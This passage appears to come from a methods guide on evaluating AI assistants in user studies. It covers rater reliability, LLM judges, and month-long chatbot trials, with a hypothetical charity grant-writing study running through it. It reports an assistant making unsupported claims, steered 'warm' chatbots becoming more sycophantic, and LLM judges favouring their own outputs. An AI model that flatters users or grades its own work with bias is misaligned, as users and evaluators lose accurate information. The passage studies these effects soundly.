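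*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) gives an example, though its main raters were language models. Other language models played customers who booked hotels and restaurants through an AI assistant. One version of the assistant had instructions to adapt to the customer's personality as the conversation revealed it. When asked which version the customer would find more satisfying, the raters chose the adaptive one in 60 percent of comparisons and the plain one in 35 percent. The adaptive version also met the customers' requirements slightly better. But the overall preference alone would not have shown that the same raters rated the adaptive version less truthful. They gave it 4.61 out of 5 for truthfulness, compared with 4.71 for the plain version, because it made more claims that the hotel and restaurant data did not support.

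Raters of transcripts are therefore more useful when they answer questions about particular events. An assistant's charm has less effect on answers to "Did the assistant point out the missing cost?" than on answers to "How helpful was the assistant?" If the charity wants ratings of both the application and the transcript, different people should rate each, so that a likeable conversation can't raise the application's score.

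Studies can also collect outside ratings alongside the user's own. *CoWriter* (2026), a study of a system for writing documents with a language model, collected ratings of the documents from the users who wrote them, from independent readers and from language models. Readers could judge whether a text sounded natural, but only the user who wrote it knew whether it made the points the user had intended.

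### Preparing the material and the raters

Before rating begins, someone who isn't a rater removes names, dates and product names, and puts every application into the same plain format. In transcripts, "Helper" can replace the name of the assistant or person who gave advice.

Each rater then gets the applications in a different random order, with some from every condition. Some raters are much stricter than others, and if a strict one happened to get most of the applications from the assistant group, the assistant would look worse than it is. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Raters answered 18 questions about each conversation from the point of view of the person looking for a film. When the researchers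 ignored differences in strictness, raters appeared not to agree at all on 17 of the 18 questions. When the researchers allowed for strictness, they found some agreement on all 18.

Raters also need a shared rubric that describes what each score means. For example, a budget might earn four points out of five if it includes every cost but leaves one unexplained. Raters practise on applications from outside the study and discuss their differences until they use the rubric in the same way. A trial run may show that the rubric needs changing. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), people compared a scriptwriter's next line in a conversation with a language model's. Pilot participants found five levels of similarity in style confusing, so the researchers reduced them to three. The researchers also chose a yes-or-no question about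 whether a line was reasonable, because people struggled to rank two reasonable lines.

The same researchers mixed in lines of known quality, some random and others paraphrases of the scriptwriter's own lines. Raters gave the random lines the lowest marks and the paraphrases the highest, which suggests that they understood the task. The charity could similarly include an application with its budget section removed.

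Training matters partly because untrained raters may be too kind. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared trained experts with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 aspects of supportive messages, perhaps because they credited writers for meaning well.

Several people should score each application without seeing each other's scores, and the researchers should report how well they agreed. For verdicts such as "fund" or "don't fund", a common measure is *Cohen's kappa*:

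κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two raters agree on 80 percent of applications and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Subasic and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.33, and all five of their raters gave the same answer for only about a quarter of the lines.

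After raters finish scoring, the researchers ask them which applications they think involved AI. Asking earlier would draw attention to authorship, and readers often rate a text lower if they think an AI wrote it. The researchers then check whether the answers differ between the groups, as they do with participants' guesses.

### What several raters add

For scores on a scale, researchers usually report *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the applications rather than between raters. Let V be the variance that comes from the applications and E the variance that comes from a single rater's errors. The reliability of one rater's scores is then r = V ÷ (V + E). Averaging the scores of k raters leaves V as it is but reduces the error variance to E ÷ k, provided that the raters' errors are independent. The reliability of the average is therefore

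V ÷ (V + E/k) = k·r ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r].

If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, five raters reach 2.0 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.77. Another five raise it only to 0.87.

The gain from adding raters also depends on what they are rating. In the study of film conversations, a single rater's reliability was 0.30 for how accurate the recommendations were and how satisfied the film-seeker would be. With about five raters, it rose to 0.69. For how human the recommender seemed, the same increase in raters raised reliability from 0.12 to only 0.41, and by the formula it would take about 25 raters to reach 0.77. Rapport was almost as hard to rate. These conversations were between two people, so the numbers may differ for chatbots, but outsiders seem to agree more about whether help was useful than about the relationship between the speakers.

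Müller and colleagues also found a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences the answers to separate questions. Conversations that scored well for satisfaction also scored well for trust and for intention to use the recommender again, and the questions about competence and responsiveness followed a similar pattern. The 18 questions therefore produced far fewer than 18 separate measurements. A few well-chosen questions are better, and the charity could have one set of raters score the budget and another score the writing.

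Raters can agree closely and still be wrong if they share a preference that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose that 20 percent of the variation in one rater's scores comes from the quality of the applications, 20 percent from their length, which is unrelated to quality, and 60 percent from individual error. Reliability is again 0.40 for one rater and 0.77 for five, but half of that 0.77 reflects length. Adding raters reduces only the individual error, so even with a thousand raters, length would affect the scores as much as quality does.

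This is a particular danger in studies of AI, because language models readily produce long, polished text. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity" without improving the ability that a study is meant to measure. The charity can set one word limit for everybody. It can also pad an application with sentences that add nothing, then give the original and the padded version to different raters. If the padded version scores higher, the rubric or the training needs more work.

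### Compassionate replies and people in distress

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, by Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), describes four experiments with 556 raters in all. The raters read short first-person descriptions of emotional experiences, half happy and half unhappy. Each description came with two replies, one by a person and one by GPT-4. Raters scored both replies for compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the better one.

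For the first two experiments, ten members of the public wrote replies, and the researchers kept those of the five whom a panel found most compassionate. In the last two, the human replies came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

| Experiment (raters) | Human writers | AI's lead in compassion, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (54) | Selected members of the public | 0.58 | not tested |
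| Second (197) | Selected members of the public | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Third (247) | Crisis responders | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Fourth (58) | Crisis responders | not tested | 0.50 |

Telling raters whether the AI or a person wrote each reply roughly halved the AI's lead in the second and third experiments but didn't remove it. In the third, raters chose the AI's reply 74 percent of the time when they weren't told and 62 percent when they were. So the AI's lead didn't depend on raters mistaking its replies for a person's. The lead was also larger for unhappy experiences than for happy ones.

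These results do not show that the AI's replies would help a person in distress more, because no such person took part. The researchers had created the descriptions themselves, so there was nobody whose mood could improve or who could say that a reply had missed the point. Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to people who receive the support.

The task also suited the AI better than the crisis responders. The responders were volunteers trained for telephone calls, in which they can ask a question and respond to the answer, but here they wrote one message to a stranger. In an additional comparison, raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected members of the public. The training may add little to a single written message, or it may teach skills that a compassion score doesn't measure, such as recognising when a caller is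 in danger.

There were also only five crisis responders, and the main analysis averaged each rater's scores across the replies. The narrow margins of error therefore indicate that other raters would probably judge these replies similarly, but not whether the results would hold for other responders' replies.

The ratings are still some evidence of whether a reply helps, since one that most readers find cold is unlikely to comfort anyone. Recipients can also rate an AI's reply higher, as the experiment on feeling heard found, at least when they don't know its source. A direct test would be to send replies to people who had written about their own troubles, and ask them how they felt right afterwards and again some days later.

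### What outsiders miss

People who write about their feelings know things that readers have to guess. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six other people then labeled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer in at least two of these.

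The researchers compared the majority verdict of the six with the writer's own labels. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45 across human raters and language models, depending on the emotion. Averaged over the emotions, raters who resembled the writer identified 29 percent of the emotions writers had marked, and the other raters identified 24 percent. Five language models identified 50 percent, and their labels matched the writers' about as often as the human raters' did (a little under 40 percent of the time). *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which outsiders' readings of emotion also often differed from people's own.

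The exact numbers somewhat understate outsiders' accuracy, because a rater who chose "sadness" when the writer had chosen "grief" was counted as wrong. Some posts were also up to a year old, so writers may have misremembered what they had felt. Even so, a team that replaces users' reports of their feelings with outsiders' impressions is measuring something different.

Conversations with an AI present the same difficulty. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people had 200 conversations with unnamed language models and recorded which of several possible replies they preferred at each point. In a pilot, three outsiders read seven of the transcripts and predicted which of two replies the user had preferred. They were right 50, 63 and 72 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They did very badly at identifying what the user had wanted from the conversation, such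 as advice or a chance to vent, though possibly only because they ticked too few boxes.

One of the three outsiders had been the user in one of those conversations. Weeks later, this person predicted their own earlier choices correctly only 60 percent of the time. A single case proves little, but it suggests that users' reports contain errors too and that researchers should collect them promptly.

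### Language models as raters

Paying five people to read every application is slow and expensive, so many researchers now use language models as raters. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues compared their model raters with human ones. Two people read each of 175 pairs of booking conversations and judged which assistant the customer would find more satisfying, or whether the two were about the same. They didn't know which version of the assistant was which, and the order was random. On average, the language models agreed with people in 59.0 percent of ratings (a kappa of 0.34), while people agreed with each other in 47.4 percent (0.19).

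Ties explain part of the low agreement. People answered "about the same" in 22 percent of ratings, while one model gave that answer in 7.4 percent and the other in 0.6 percent. When both raters picked a winner, models agreed with people 76.3 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 65.1 percent of the time.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply by being more consistent. Suppose each person picks the more popular of two assistants 80 percent of the time, and a model always picks it. The model then agrees with each person 80 percent of the time. Two people agree when both pick the popular assistant or both pick the other, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases. The model predicts popular opinion well, but that opinion could still be wrong about the customer. Nobody could have checked in this study, because the customers were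 language models too.

Results elsewhere are more mixed. In the study with the scriptwriters' conversations, Subasic and colleagues had language models rate how closely two lines matched in content and style. The models' scores correlated only weakly with people's, between 0.15 and 0.40 depending on the question and the answer format, while a simple automatic measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.58 for content. The models were least dependable where people disagreed, which is where a researcher would most want another opinion. With a yes-or-no format, they matched the people's verdict 93 percent of the time when all five people had given the same answer, but about 76 percent when only two of the five had.

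Narrow questions help when a language model does the rating. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) asked a model whether a message really responded to what an assistant had just written. Its yes-or-no answers agreed well with people's (kappa 0.73). For the charity, a model might be a good choice for checking whether an application states how many people the project will serve, but a poor one for deciding how persuasive the application is.

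### Models that favour their own style

The greatest risk for a study of AI help is that the rater may favour AI writing regardless of its quality. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated unlabelled stories by human and AI authors. People found the two sets largely indistinguishable in quality. The model rated the AI stories much higher and gave all of them perfect scores on several criteria, including originality. If the charity used such a grader, volunteers who pasted in the assistant's text would appear to write much better applications, even if no human reader thought them better.

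A model may also favour text from itself in particular. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. To measure self-preference, the researchers kept the answer the same and changed the judge:

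self-preference = average place given by the other seven models − place given by the model that wrote the answer.

On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did. All eight showed the effect, but its size varied greatly:

| Model | Average place of its answers (all judges) | How often it ranked its own answer above a rival's | Self-preference, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
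| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

The third column is misleading on its own because, although Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, the other models usually ranked them first too. Qwen 3.8 27B rarely put its own answers first, because they were the weakest, but it still ranked them a little higher than the other models did. The average effect was about half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models ranked whole consultations with a simulated patient. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' ratings, so their results show that models rank their own answers higher than other models do, but not whose rankings are closer to the truth.

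AI judges also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open models, using different models to write and to judge. A simple comparison of how much each judge favoured its own family made Qwen look strongly biased (16 percentage points) and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, both families got 7.6 points more support from their own judge than from the others. Across all four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Accounting for blinded human readers' verdicts didn't reduce it.

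Familiar wording probably explains much of this preference. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to that judge, word for word, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61 percent. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports this explanation. Blind self-preference disappeared when its judges rated selections of story requirements from a shared list, which carry no writing style. It returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, whether or not that was true. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) found that labels naming the type of author also shifted verdicts on literary passages, by 34.3 percentage points for language models and 13.7 for people. Researchers therefore need to remove authorship labels for model raters too.

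Giving models a rubric does not stop them from favouring their own answers. In the medical study, they did so about as much with a rubric (1.22 places) as without one (1.26). *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found this bias in rubric-based scoring, and on a health test and a coding test the bias grew with the length of the answer. Apart from self-preference, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average in the medical study, though longer answers may also have contained more useful information.

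### Checking a model before using it

The simplest precaution is to choose a grader from a different model family than the assistant. If the grader compares two texts, it should do so in both orders. The graders that Awuni and colleagues tested chose the first text 78 percent of the time, and in 55 percent of pairs they named a different winner when the order changed, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

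To test for self-preference, researchers can have several models grade the same texts, as in the medical study. They can also use answers known to be wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own wrong answer because the question was too hard for it. A fair test compares how often the model does this with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also compares answers of equal quality instead of counting how often a model chooses its own.

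These tests can't detect a bias toward AI text that all the models share, so the charity also needs human raters. It can draw a random sample of applications from both groups and have the model and trained, blinded raters grade the same ones. Suppose the raters give an average of 70 points to applications from the assistant group and 60 to those from volunteers who worked alone, while the model gives 84 and 69. The model's higher marks overall don't distort the comparison, because they apply to both groups. But the model scores the groups 15 points apart and the raters score them 10 apart, so by the raters' standard the model's scores overstate the assistant's benefit by 5 points. If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the charity should use the raters' scores for its main outcome and use the model only to check facts, such as whether the budget adds up.

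## Studies that last for weeks

The charity's graders can score an application that a volunteer wrote in one afternoon. But people who adopt an assistant may use it for months, and their first impressions may not last. If the charity gives its volunteers the assistant for a month, they may try it on everything in the first week because it is new. By the fourth week, some may use it out of habit or fondness, and others may have given up on it.

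Repeated use also gives volunteers more chances to work out which model they have. If each session independently carries a 5 percent chance that a volunteer notices something revealing, the chance that she notices nothing in 20 sessions is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Some volunteers also leave during the study, perhaps because they dislike the model they were given, and its supplier may update it before the study ends.

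### A chatbot at five strengths of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth precisely and followed its users for four weeks. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. As such a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers assembled thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one distant. From these they trained another list of numbers, v. Adding v to the activations of one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. During a conversation, the software replaced that layer's activations h with

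h + λ·v,

where λ set the strength of the warmth. The five versions had λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and at 0 the model behaved as usual. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and tried to become closer to the user. The coldest was formal and kept its distance.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. A participant with a cold chatbot could ask it to talk like a close friend, and many might do so over 20 sessions. In tests that simulated such requests, models that had only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point warmth scale. Llama shifted by less than 0.25 points when the researchers steered it slightly more strongly than in the trial.

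Steering only slightly changed the model's scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the average sycophancy score rose from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5, a range a little wider than the trial's. The "warm" versions were therefore also more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British government policy, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87 percent of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

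After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues compared the two warm versions with the two cold ones, averaging over the month:

| Rating | Advantage of the warm versions (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.40 points (5.35 to 9.45) |
| Likeable | 5.44 points (3.42 to 7.46) |
| Helpful | 0.22 points (−1.85 to 2.29) |

People liked the warm versions better but didn't find them more helpful, and the interval for the difference in helpfulness extends only about 2 points in either direction. So a pleasant manner doesn't always raise ratings of usefulness. The table compares warm versions with cold ones and leaves out the ordinary version, so it doesn't show what warmth adds to a normal chatbot. People liked the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) best, and liked the warmest one less.

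In the first session, users rated the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen by 62 percent, to about 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions dropped by 0.17 points per session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people getting used to the cold chatbot. Researchers would have missed this if they had followed only the warm one. A developer who chose between the versions after one session would have greatly overestimated how much users would prefer the warm one a month later.

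Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner, not what people heard about its quality, so their study does not show that an expectation effect wears off. To find out how long the effect of a flattering description lasts, researchers would have to vary the description too and keep measuring for weeks.

### Whether attachment grew

Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as growing attachment.

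Most of the rise, however, came in the final week. After the first three Fridays the conversations started again on Monday, but on the fourth they were over, so some of the added sadness may come from the ending rather than from a steadily growing bond. The comparison between warm and cold versions is safer, because everyone faced the same ending. People's feeling that the chatbot understood them was also 10.34 points stronger with the warm versions, but it declined over the month.

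Because questionnaires can be biased, Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural measure. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent said goodbye. They had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9), which suggests that the choice partly reflects attachment. But it seems to reflect other things too, since many people said goodbye even to the coldest version, and the warm and cold versions did not differ detectably on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. Perhaps some said goodbye out of politeness and got a cold reply.

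The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But the researchers recruited separate samples for the two studies, and people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may be fonder of chatbots to begin with. The researchers could have removed this problem by recruiting people who agreed to either schedule, then randomly assigning them to one session or 20.

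The researchers also classified participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness about conversations ending rose or fell over time. For 23.0 percent, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers called a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because the classification used only the direction of each change, and a small drop in liking counted as much as a large one.

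Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). Any benefit or harm from warmth over the four weeks was therefore probably no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Whether talking to any chatbot for a month helps is less clear, because the only people who hadn't done so were in the single-session study. Compared with them, people who discussed policy for a month had slightly better emotional health at the end, and people who discussed their feelings had about the same. Differences between the samples could explain either result.

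### What the participants knew

Kirk and colleagues report that participants gave informed consent and that the research aims were explained to everyone at the end. They do not report whether participants knew beforehand that the chatbot came in warmer and colder versions, or whether anyone asked participants which version they thought they had. Each person used only one version, which made it harder to judge how warm or cold it was. But a third of them had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and may have noticed that this one was unusually friendly or curt.

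The researchers asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations. People whose chatbot had a memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, and those whose chatbot had none averaged 33.0, so most could tell. Yet among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. Apparently, a friendly chatbot can seem to know its user even when it has kept nothing from the day before. A study of memory therefore can't treat people's belief that their chatbot has one as proof that their group assignment leaked, because some of that belief may come from the chatbot's manner.

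People who had talked to a warm version for a month also gave ratings that were 11.01 points higher for how conscious AI assistants seem and 4.93 points higher for whether they really have consciousness and feelings. After a single session, the effect on the second rating was too small to detect, so researchers running a one-day study might have concluded that a chatbot's manner doesn't affect such beliefs.

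### Four other designs

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants either typed or talked with a chatbot voice that was neutral or expressive, and they discussed personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle.

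Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, recruited 1,400 Americans for another three-week trial. Three groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to tell an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Participants in these experiments had only one five-minute chat, but the experiments are relevant to who stays in a longer study.

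| Study | Compared with | What was blinded | What the comparison can show | Recorded without asking participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Other voices and other topics | At most the style of voice; people knew whether they typed or spoke, and about what | What voice or topic changes, but not what using AI changes | Minutes of use and messages |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Nothing; the interviewer also knew each person's task | What Replika does beyond a daily pastime | Little beyond screenshots of daily use |
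| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging versions, and no AI | Which version people had, but not whether they had one | What affirmation changes, and what the whole course of conversations changes | Conversations and attendance |
| Shi and colleagues, short chats | A human listener | Nothing; people learned who their partner was before they began | Whether AI or a stranger does better among people who wanted each | Empathy in the AI's replies, as scored by a language model |

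In all four, participants themselves reported the outcomes that concern their feelings and relationships, including how much time they spent with other people.

### What a missing comparison group costs

Across all of Fang and colleagues' conditions, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but spent less time with others. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't attribute either change to it. They point out that holidays or the season could be responsible.

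People who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they didn't assign how long each person used the chatbot. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The researchers also didn't measure dependence until after a week of use, so the baseline includes any attachment that formed in the first few days.

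Among people with equal daily use, the researchers also found less loneliness and dependence in those who spoke to the chatbot than in those who typed. But the assigned mode affected daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes for text, 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive one. At six minutes a day, the comparison therefore matches unusually keen typers with typical speakers, even though random assignment had made the groups alike.

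Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study a question that doesn't need a group without AI. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues. The share who would rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent among those with personal topics and from 24.9 to 34.4 percent among those free to choose their topics, but went from 20.2 to 19.0 percent among those with impersonal topics. The season was the same for everyone, so it can't easily explain why the groups changed differently.

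However, the groups already differed at the start, 31.6 percent versus 20.2 percent. If they were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. It may mean that different kinds of people had dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference, which helps, but people who drop out can differ in other ways too.

### Word games and the role of anthropomorphism

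Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between people who used Replika and people who played the word games in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group wanted company and support more than the word-game group did after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not at the end. The trial could have missed small effects because only 155 people finished it.

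They then asked whether anthropomorphism acts as a *mediator*, a step through which one thing leads to another. People who wanted company more on the first day attributed more feeling, consciousness and agency to Replika. Those who attributed more of these traits to it also said that it had affected their social life more. In a mediation analysis, researchers multiply the strengths of the two links:

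indirect effect = a × b = 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16.

Here, a is the link from wanting company to anthropomorphism, and b is the link from anthropomorphism to reported social impact. The total association was 0.29, so Guingrich and Graziano attribute a little over half of it to anthropomorphism.

The calculation describes a causal chain only if anthropomorphism changes people's social lives, and nobody assigned participants to anthropomorphise. The results for the word games are a reason to doubt that it does. People attributed some humanlike traits to the games too, and b was almost the same, at 0.31, but it's hard to believe that seeing a mind in a crossword changes someone's friendships. More likely, people who give high answers to one unusual question about their daily task also give high answers to the next. But the link a was close to zero for the games, so the wish for company does seem to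 matter specifically for how people see a chatbot.

Anthropomorphism also had no detectable relation to people's scores on a general scale of social health, which doesn't mention Replika. As with other outcomes, people's answers about how much a system affected them differ from their answers about how they are. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to vary the humanlike cues, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth.

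### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues extended Cheng and colleagues' single-conversation work on sycophancy. Their baseline was a neutral version of the chatbot, which is a better comparison than one instructed to disapprove. Because language models tend to agree with users, they added a second step that removed affirming phrases from the neutral version's replies. The topics were situations in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

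Participants with the affirming version were more inclined to ask it for advice than those with the neutral version. The gap between their inclination to turn to friends and family and to the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also a little less satisfied with their social life (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so that result needs repeating. The researchers found no difference in the time people said they spent with others.

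Users also rated the affirming chatbot as more helpful, and its advantage lasted the full three weeks. This seems to conflict with the finding that warmth didn't raise helpfulness. One possible reason is that participants in the warmth trial often discussed policy, where the chatbot argued for a set position and had fewer chances to approve of what the user had done. Another is that "helpful" can refer to comfort as well as advice. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about these separately in another experiment, which had 391 participants and lasted one session. The affirming version scored much higher for emotional support and for recognition of the user's strengths, but not detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives. Because a single question about helpfulness can mix comfort and advice, the charity should ask volunteers what the assistant helped with.

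The group with no AI filled in the first and last surveys and did nothing in between. Comparing it with an AI group would show the combined effect of all the conversations, including the effect of thinking about one's problems 12 times. A group that wrote about the same dilemmas on the same days would better isolate the chatbot's contribution.

### People who wanted the AI and people who got it

Shi and colleagues' study of short chats included 944 people after exclusions. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a stranger. Among people who had chosen a stranger, ratings of empathy and enjoyment were not detectably higher for the AI, though satisfaction was somewhat higher. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the user had chosen the AI.

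So people rated similar replies differently depending on what they had wanted. Getting what they asked for probably isn't the main reason, because people who asked for a stranger and got one were no happier with the stranger than people who got one after asking for the AI. Beliefs about AI are a more likely reason, since people who chose it had said beforehand that they expected it to be less judgemental and give better advice than a person. But those beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and people may hold them because chatbots have suited them in the past.

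Partners weren't assigned perfectly at random either. If the software couldn't find a stranger within three minutes, it moved the participant to the AI without telling them. This probably happened more at quiet times of day, so the AI group may include slightly more people who were online at those times.

### Who is left at the end

Such differences matter in a long study because people can drop out. Suppose 100 volunteers start with the assistant. Sixty like the idea of AI and rate the assistant 6 out of 7, and 40 don't and rate it 4, for an average of 5.2. If 20 of the doubters quit, the average among those who remain is 5.5, although nobody has changed their mind. The same dropouts could also hide a decline in everyone's opinion.

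In the warmth trial, 91 percent of participants finished, with no sign that any version lost more people than another. Guingrich and Graziano kept 85 percent and analysed only those who finished. Of the 28 who left, about 12 were in the Replika group and 16 in the games group.

Fang and colleagues analysed 981 people, but Shi and colleagues report that 2,539 had enrolled. Those excluded included 644 people who missed too many daily tasks and 535 who lacked a first or last survey. The results therefore describe people who will talk to ChatGPT almost every day for a month when paid to. The researchers also removed 29 people who typed despite being assigned to speak. This rule could remove people only from the voice groups, so it may have excluded people who disliked speaking to a chatbot but not those who disliked typing to one.

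Even a high retention figure needs checking. Ibrahim and colleagues report that 84.3 percent of people with an AI completed all 12 sessions, and that 90 percent of those without one completed both surveys. The first figure excludes anyone who missed a single session, so the two aren't comparable. Their test found no significant difference in dropout, but its result (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fits a comparison of three groups, so it probably covered only the three AI versions.

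Paying people to stay reduces dropout but makes it hard to tell whether they would have used the system anyway. Guingrich and Graziano paid a bonus for each week with at least five days of use, and people in both groups averaged 6.6 days. Four weeks after the study and its payments ended, 62 percent of the games group said they had kept playing for at least a few days, while 22 percent of the Replika group said they had kept chatting. The researchers conclude that the chatbot was less habit-forming than the games. That is fair for these participants, but a puzzle that appears once a day is a demanding comparison because it encourages daily use.

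### When the model changes

A company can replace a model or change its instructions during a month-long study, so if volunteers' ratings drop in the third week, the cause may be boredom or an update. An update can change a model's manner as well as its ability. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025 for how much they sought a relationship with the user, and the average score rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Some users of companion apps were reportedly distressed when the service changed, so an update could also alter the attachment that a study is trying to measure.

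Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by running their own copy of the model. Ibrahim and colleagues requested a dated version of GPT-4o from its supplier. Researchers who use a consumer app such as Replika depend on whatever version its maker provides that day. They can at least send the app the same 20 test messages every morning and check the replies for sudden changes in length, tone or accuracy.

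Staggered starting dates help too. If volunteers start in four groups, one week apart, an update to the assistant reaches each group at a different stage. A drop in ratings on the same date in every group suggests that an update caused it, while a drop in each group's third week suggests that people are tiring of the assistant.

If a study uses one model version throughout, its results may not apply to newer versions. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments from January to April 2026 with a model version from November 2024. How people respond to being agreed with may change slowly, but an estimate of how much an assistant improves grant applications can be out of date before the study ends. The charity could run the month-long study on one version and then repeat one short task with the current one.

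### A month with the charity's assistant

For the charity, a schedule might look like this:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before assignment | Fix the model, its instructions and its memory settings. Have each volunteer write a short application unaided and say how much she expects an assistant to help. |
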